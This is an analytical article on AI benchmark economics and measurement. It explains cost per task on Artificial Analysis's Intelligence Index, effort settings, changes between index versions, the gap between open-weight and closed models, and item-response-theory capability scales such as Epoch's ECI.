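A blended price still leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Cost per task includes this by using the tokens that each model consumed on the Intelligence Index:

cost per task = sum over the tests of w × (C × cached price + I × input price + O × output price) / n

Here w is the test's weight in the Index, n is its number of tasks, and C, I and O are the cached input, other input and output tokens used on the whole test. A task that used 2 million cached tokens, 100,000 other input tokens and 40,000 output tokens would cost $1.00 + $0.50 + $1.00 = $2.50 at the prices in the earlier example. With no caching, it would cost $11.50.

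This helps explain why providers of GLM-5.3 differ by a factor of 21 in blended price but by a factor of almost 77 in cost per task. The most expensive endpoint, at $34.52 per task, also served the smallest measured share of input from its cache, 67%. Most of the others served more than 95%.

A model with a higher price per token can cost no more to use if it needs fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra's list prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol when it came out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's separate Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding products, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about the same per task. On the Intelligence Index, the reduction in tokens was smaller, so Astra cost more than Sol. Models with the same list prices can also differ in cost. Willison notes that Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon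 had the same list prices, although Google said Argon used fewer tokens per turn.

Cost per task also depends on which tasks are in the Index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed that model at $1.67 under version 4.1.1. Later that month the figure was $3.26 under version 4.3.2, and in October it was $6.24 under version 5, although OpenAI had not changed the list price. Costs are therefore comparable only within the same version, and someone whose own tasks are shorter or longer than those in the Index will pay a different amount.

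The measure counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers should care about the cost per success. If a model succeeds with probability p and each attempt is independent, it needs 1/p attempts on average. A $1 attempt that works a quarter of the time costs $4 per success, while a $3 attempt that works 90% of the time costs about $3.33. In practice, a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again, so this calculation understates the cheaper model's cost per success. The buyer also has to notice each failure, which takes time.

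### Effort settings

In the October 2026 results, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 at low and at max effort is much wider than the gaps between the leading models:

| Model | Effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 35 | $0.98 |

At max effort, Opus 5.5 scored 3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol but cost about eight times as much. At low effort, Opus cost slightly less than Sol at max and scored 20 points lower. A ranking that listed only the models' names would put Opus first, and a reader might run it at low effort and get much worse results than Sol could give for a little more money. Each score should therefore be listed with its effort setting, and preferably its cost.

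The highest setting is not always the best. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher on the Coding Agent Index at xhigh than at max, the next setting up.

Newer models can quickly make such comparisons out of date. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task.

### Time per task

Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task from token counts and speed, rather than by timing its Index runs. For each test, it divides the average number of output tokens per task by the model's headline output speed, then takes the weighted average across tests. Through Z AI's endpoint, GLM-5.3 takes an estimated 26.5 minutes per task at max effort and 15.0 minutes at low effort.

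This method keeps a temporary slowdown during a test run from distorting the result, but it leaves out the time tools take. An agent that waits ten minutes for a program to compile gets the same estimate as one that waits ten seconds. The estimate also leaves out any time a person spends checking the work.

Using one average speed for every task adds another error. If an endpoint produces 80 tokens per second on one workload and 20 on another, the average is 50, which gives an estimate of 20 seconds for 1,000 tokens. The actual times are 12.5 and 50 seconds, an average of about 31. The estimate is therefore too low for an endpoint whose speed varies a lot between workloads, if its speed varies in the same way across the Index tasks.

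## Who uses the scores, and which comparisons hold

On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

Writers use rankings like this one to check what labs say about their own models. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Willison called Artificial Analysis's results the most interesting independent analysis so far. They put Grok 4 first with 73, three points ahead of models from OpenAI and Google. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its own tests showed the model about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares these claims with the model's Index score of 55, second only to Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison added that no open-weight model had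 scored so well against the frontier before.

Trade publications pass the results on to a wider audience. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported Artificial Analysis's findings on the model's price and token use. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls the Index "an important measuring stick". DeepLearning.AI is the education company of Andrew Ng, an investor in Artificial Analysis.

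Other testers do not always agree on the order at the top. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a benchmark called GDPx, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but finds it weak at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index. Both models are near the top, but which is better depends on the work.

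### Research on falling prices

Researchers have made more use of the company's price data. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling. They collected old copies of Artificial Analysis' price pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and took the lowest price for each model. Epoch AI supplied the models' scores and token counts on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The researchers multiplied token counts by prices to get the cost of running each benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 price points from 93 models.

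They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

Here t is time, ε is random error, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. For example, if β₂ were −2, the cost would fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

The main estimate, a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, covers only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model beat on both score and cost. When the researchers included every model, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose hosts compete on price, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a factor of about 3 a year.

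The rate of decline varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 price points, too few to rule out that the cost didn't fall.

Two choices may make the fall look steeper than it was. Gundlach and colleagues left out price rises, which usually happened because a cheap provider had stopped hosting an old model. They also paired the cheapest provider's price with scores that Epoch may have measured through a different provider, and some cheap providers serve a less accurate version of a model. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a fivefold fall.

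The total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A buyer who always moves to the best model may therefore save nothing.

The study compares models over time without using the Intelligence Index. Its benchmarks stayed the same throughout, while the Index changed several times.

### How the Index has changed

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* runs from 1.0 in January 2024 to 5.0.1 in November 2026. September 2026 alone brought four new versions. The history gives only dates for the versions up to 2.0, but it lists the main changes since then:

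| Version | In use | Main additions | Main removals | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | February to August 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | 73 (Grok 4, July) |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | August 2025 | AIME 2025, IFBench, AA-LCR | AIME 2024, MATH-500 | – |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | None listed | – |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | 51 (GPT-5.2, January) |
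| 4.1 | June to September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | – |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September to October 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPQA Diamond, τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5, October) |
| 5.0 | From October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5, October) |

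Artificial Analysis removed tests in version 4.0 because they were saturated, meaning the best models already scored close to the maximum. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5.2 had reached 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Artificial Analysis gave the same reason for dropping GPQA Diamond in version 4.2.

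The best models improved greatly between July 2025 and November 2026, but the top Index score fell from 73, for Grok 4, to 62, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Joining the top scores into one line would therefore wrongly suggest that models got worse. In January 2026 the best model solved 12% of the physics problems in CritPt. By October the best score was 72% on the hard subset of a revised version, although models could by then run code. Over the same months, the top Index score rose from 51 to 58.

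A reset can also lower the score of a model that has not changed. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 0528 scored 68 in the results Willison quoted for Grok 4 in July 2025. Less than a month later, after Artificial Analysis added new tests to the Index, it scored 59.

If every model lost the same number of points, a simple correction would repair the trend. The change to version 5 shows that no such correction exists. The older scores below are those that Willison quoted on 23 October, and the newer ones are those that Artificial Analysis published four days later:

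| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

Kimi went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind. Even a smaller revision can change how significant a launch seems. The first results for GPT-6 Astra, relayed by OODA Loop, showed it performing close to GPT-5.6 Sol. With version 4.2, on 4 September, the company reported that Astra scored 4 points higher than Sol. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol and tied for first place.

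The company has a reasonable defence. It says it held back updates to keep the Index stable through major launches, until frontier models were advancing too fast for it to wait. Keeping the old tests would preserve a continuous history, but the Index would no longer distinguish between the leading models, which is what most readers want it to do.

Users can avoid the problem by treating each version as a separate measure. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of 110 models, stores the totals for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and lets visitors choose which one to sort by. Similarly, a forecasting question such as "Will any model score above 80 by the end of 2027?" has no clear answer unless its writer specifies a version and what happens if the company retires it.

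### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The change of version matters most for the claim that open-weight models have nearly caught up. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5.

One explanation is that the new tests, which are harder and more often private, revealed a gap that the old ones missed. In partial support of this, Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The other explanation is that the new selection of tests and their weights happen to favour what closed models do well.

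The results for individual tests help in judging between the two. Multiplying each difference between Opus and Kimi by the test's weight gives its share of the 12-point gap:

| Test | Private? | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
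| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

(Kimi's FrontierCode score is an upper limit, because the best open-weight model on that test was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 28%.)

These four tests make up half the weight of the Index and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The two models have almost the same combined score on the other half, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi scored 67%, the highest of any model.

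More than half of the gap comes from two public tests, whose questions any lab could have trained on, so secrecy can explain less than half of it. If tuning to public questions were the main reason for Kimi's high score under version 4.3, it should have helped on HLE-Diamond too, but Kimi trails there by 31 percentage points. Kimi's real weaknesses seem to be in advanced science, hard academic questions and code that meets maintainers' standards.

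But the size of the overall gap depends heavily on the weights. Kimi trails by an average of about 22 percentage points on the four tests in the table and by about 2 on the rest. Different weights could produce almost any gap between those two figures. Version 4.3 gave 20% of its weight to earlier forms of HLE-Diamond and CritPt and did not include the other two tests. Version 5 gives the four tests a combined 50%. Both explanations are partly right, since the new tests show real differences and the weights turned them into a gap of 12 points.

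Better evidence could settle how much tuning contributes. Zapier's AutomationBench has public tasks as well as the private ones that count towards the Index. If open-weight models scored lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, and the drop was larger than for closed models, that would suggest tuning. Recalculating the version 5 results with the old weights, using only the tests both versions share, would isolate the effect of the weights.

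A third figure, 26 points, is the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best models that anyone could download when version 5 came out. Opus 5.5 scored 58, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the released model performs like the one that Artificial Analysis tested through Moonshot's service, the gap shrank from 26 points to 12 in nine days, although neither Opus nor Kimi had become more capable. New closed models then widened it again. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, about 16 points above Kimi's launch score, and Fable 5.2 ranks higher still.

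A downloadable model can also be hard to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, these take up about 1.5 terabytes, so most users will still depend on a provider.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Exam boards solved a similar problem long ago. They compare students who sat different papers by estimating how hard each paper was, using a set of methods called item response theory. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models. Epoch AI calculates the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark as:

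expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of results and publishes a 90% interval for each model's capability.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 140, a new one has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the old test, which implies a capability of about 150. Model B scores 62% on the new test, which implies about 160, so B is the stronger model despite its lower score. Epoch estimates the difficulties from the scores of models that took both tests. If A also took the new test, for instance, it should score about 38%. With enough such overlaps, Epoch can compare two models that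 never took the same test.

The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, and older scores can shift slightly when new results arrive.

Artificial Analysis introduced its own scale of this kind, the Progress Index, with version 5. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The company now uses it for charts of progress over time, including those that compare countries or compare open-weight with proprietary models. It also uses levels of the index to track how the cost and speed of a given capability change. Because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, its scale should avoid one weakness of the ECI, which includes some scores that developers reported about their own models. But outsiders can check Epoch's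 scale more easily, because Epoch publishes its equations and assumptions, while Artificial Analysis describes its method in one sentence.

Both scales are meant to summarise general capability in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, deliberately uses the simplest model possible. According to Epoch AI, researchers from Google DeepMind collaborated on the work and also funded it.

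GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index in September, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Fable 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a programmer who chose by overall ECI would pick the lower-scoring model for their work.

A common scale also doesn't remove the influence of bad tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' quality from their benchmark results and found that the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then left out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 means identical, but the distances between models did change, and the yearly rate of price decline moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of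 the original estimate. A trend on the Progress Index or the ECI depends on those distances, so it could be wrong even when the ranking is right.
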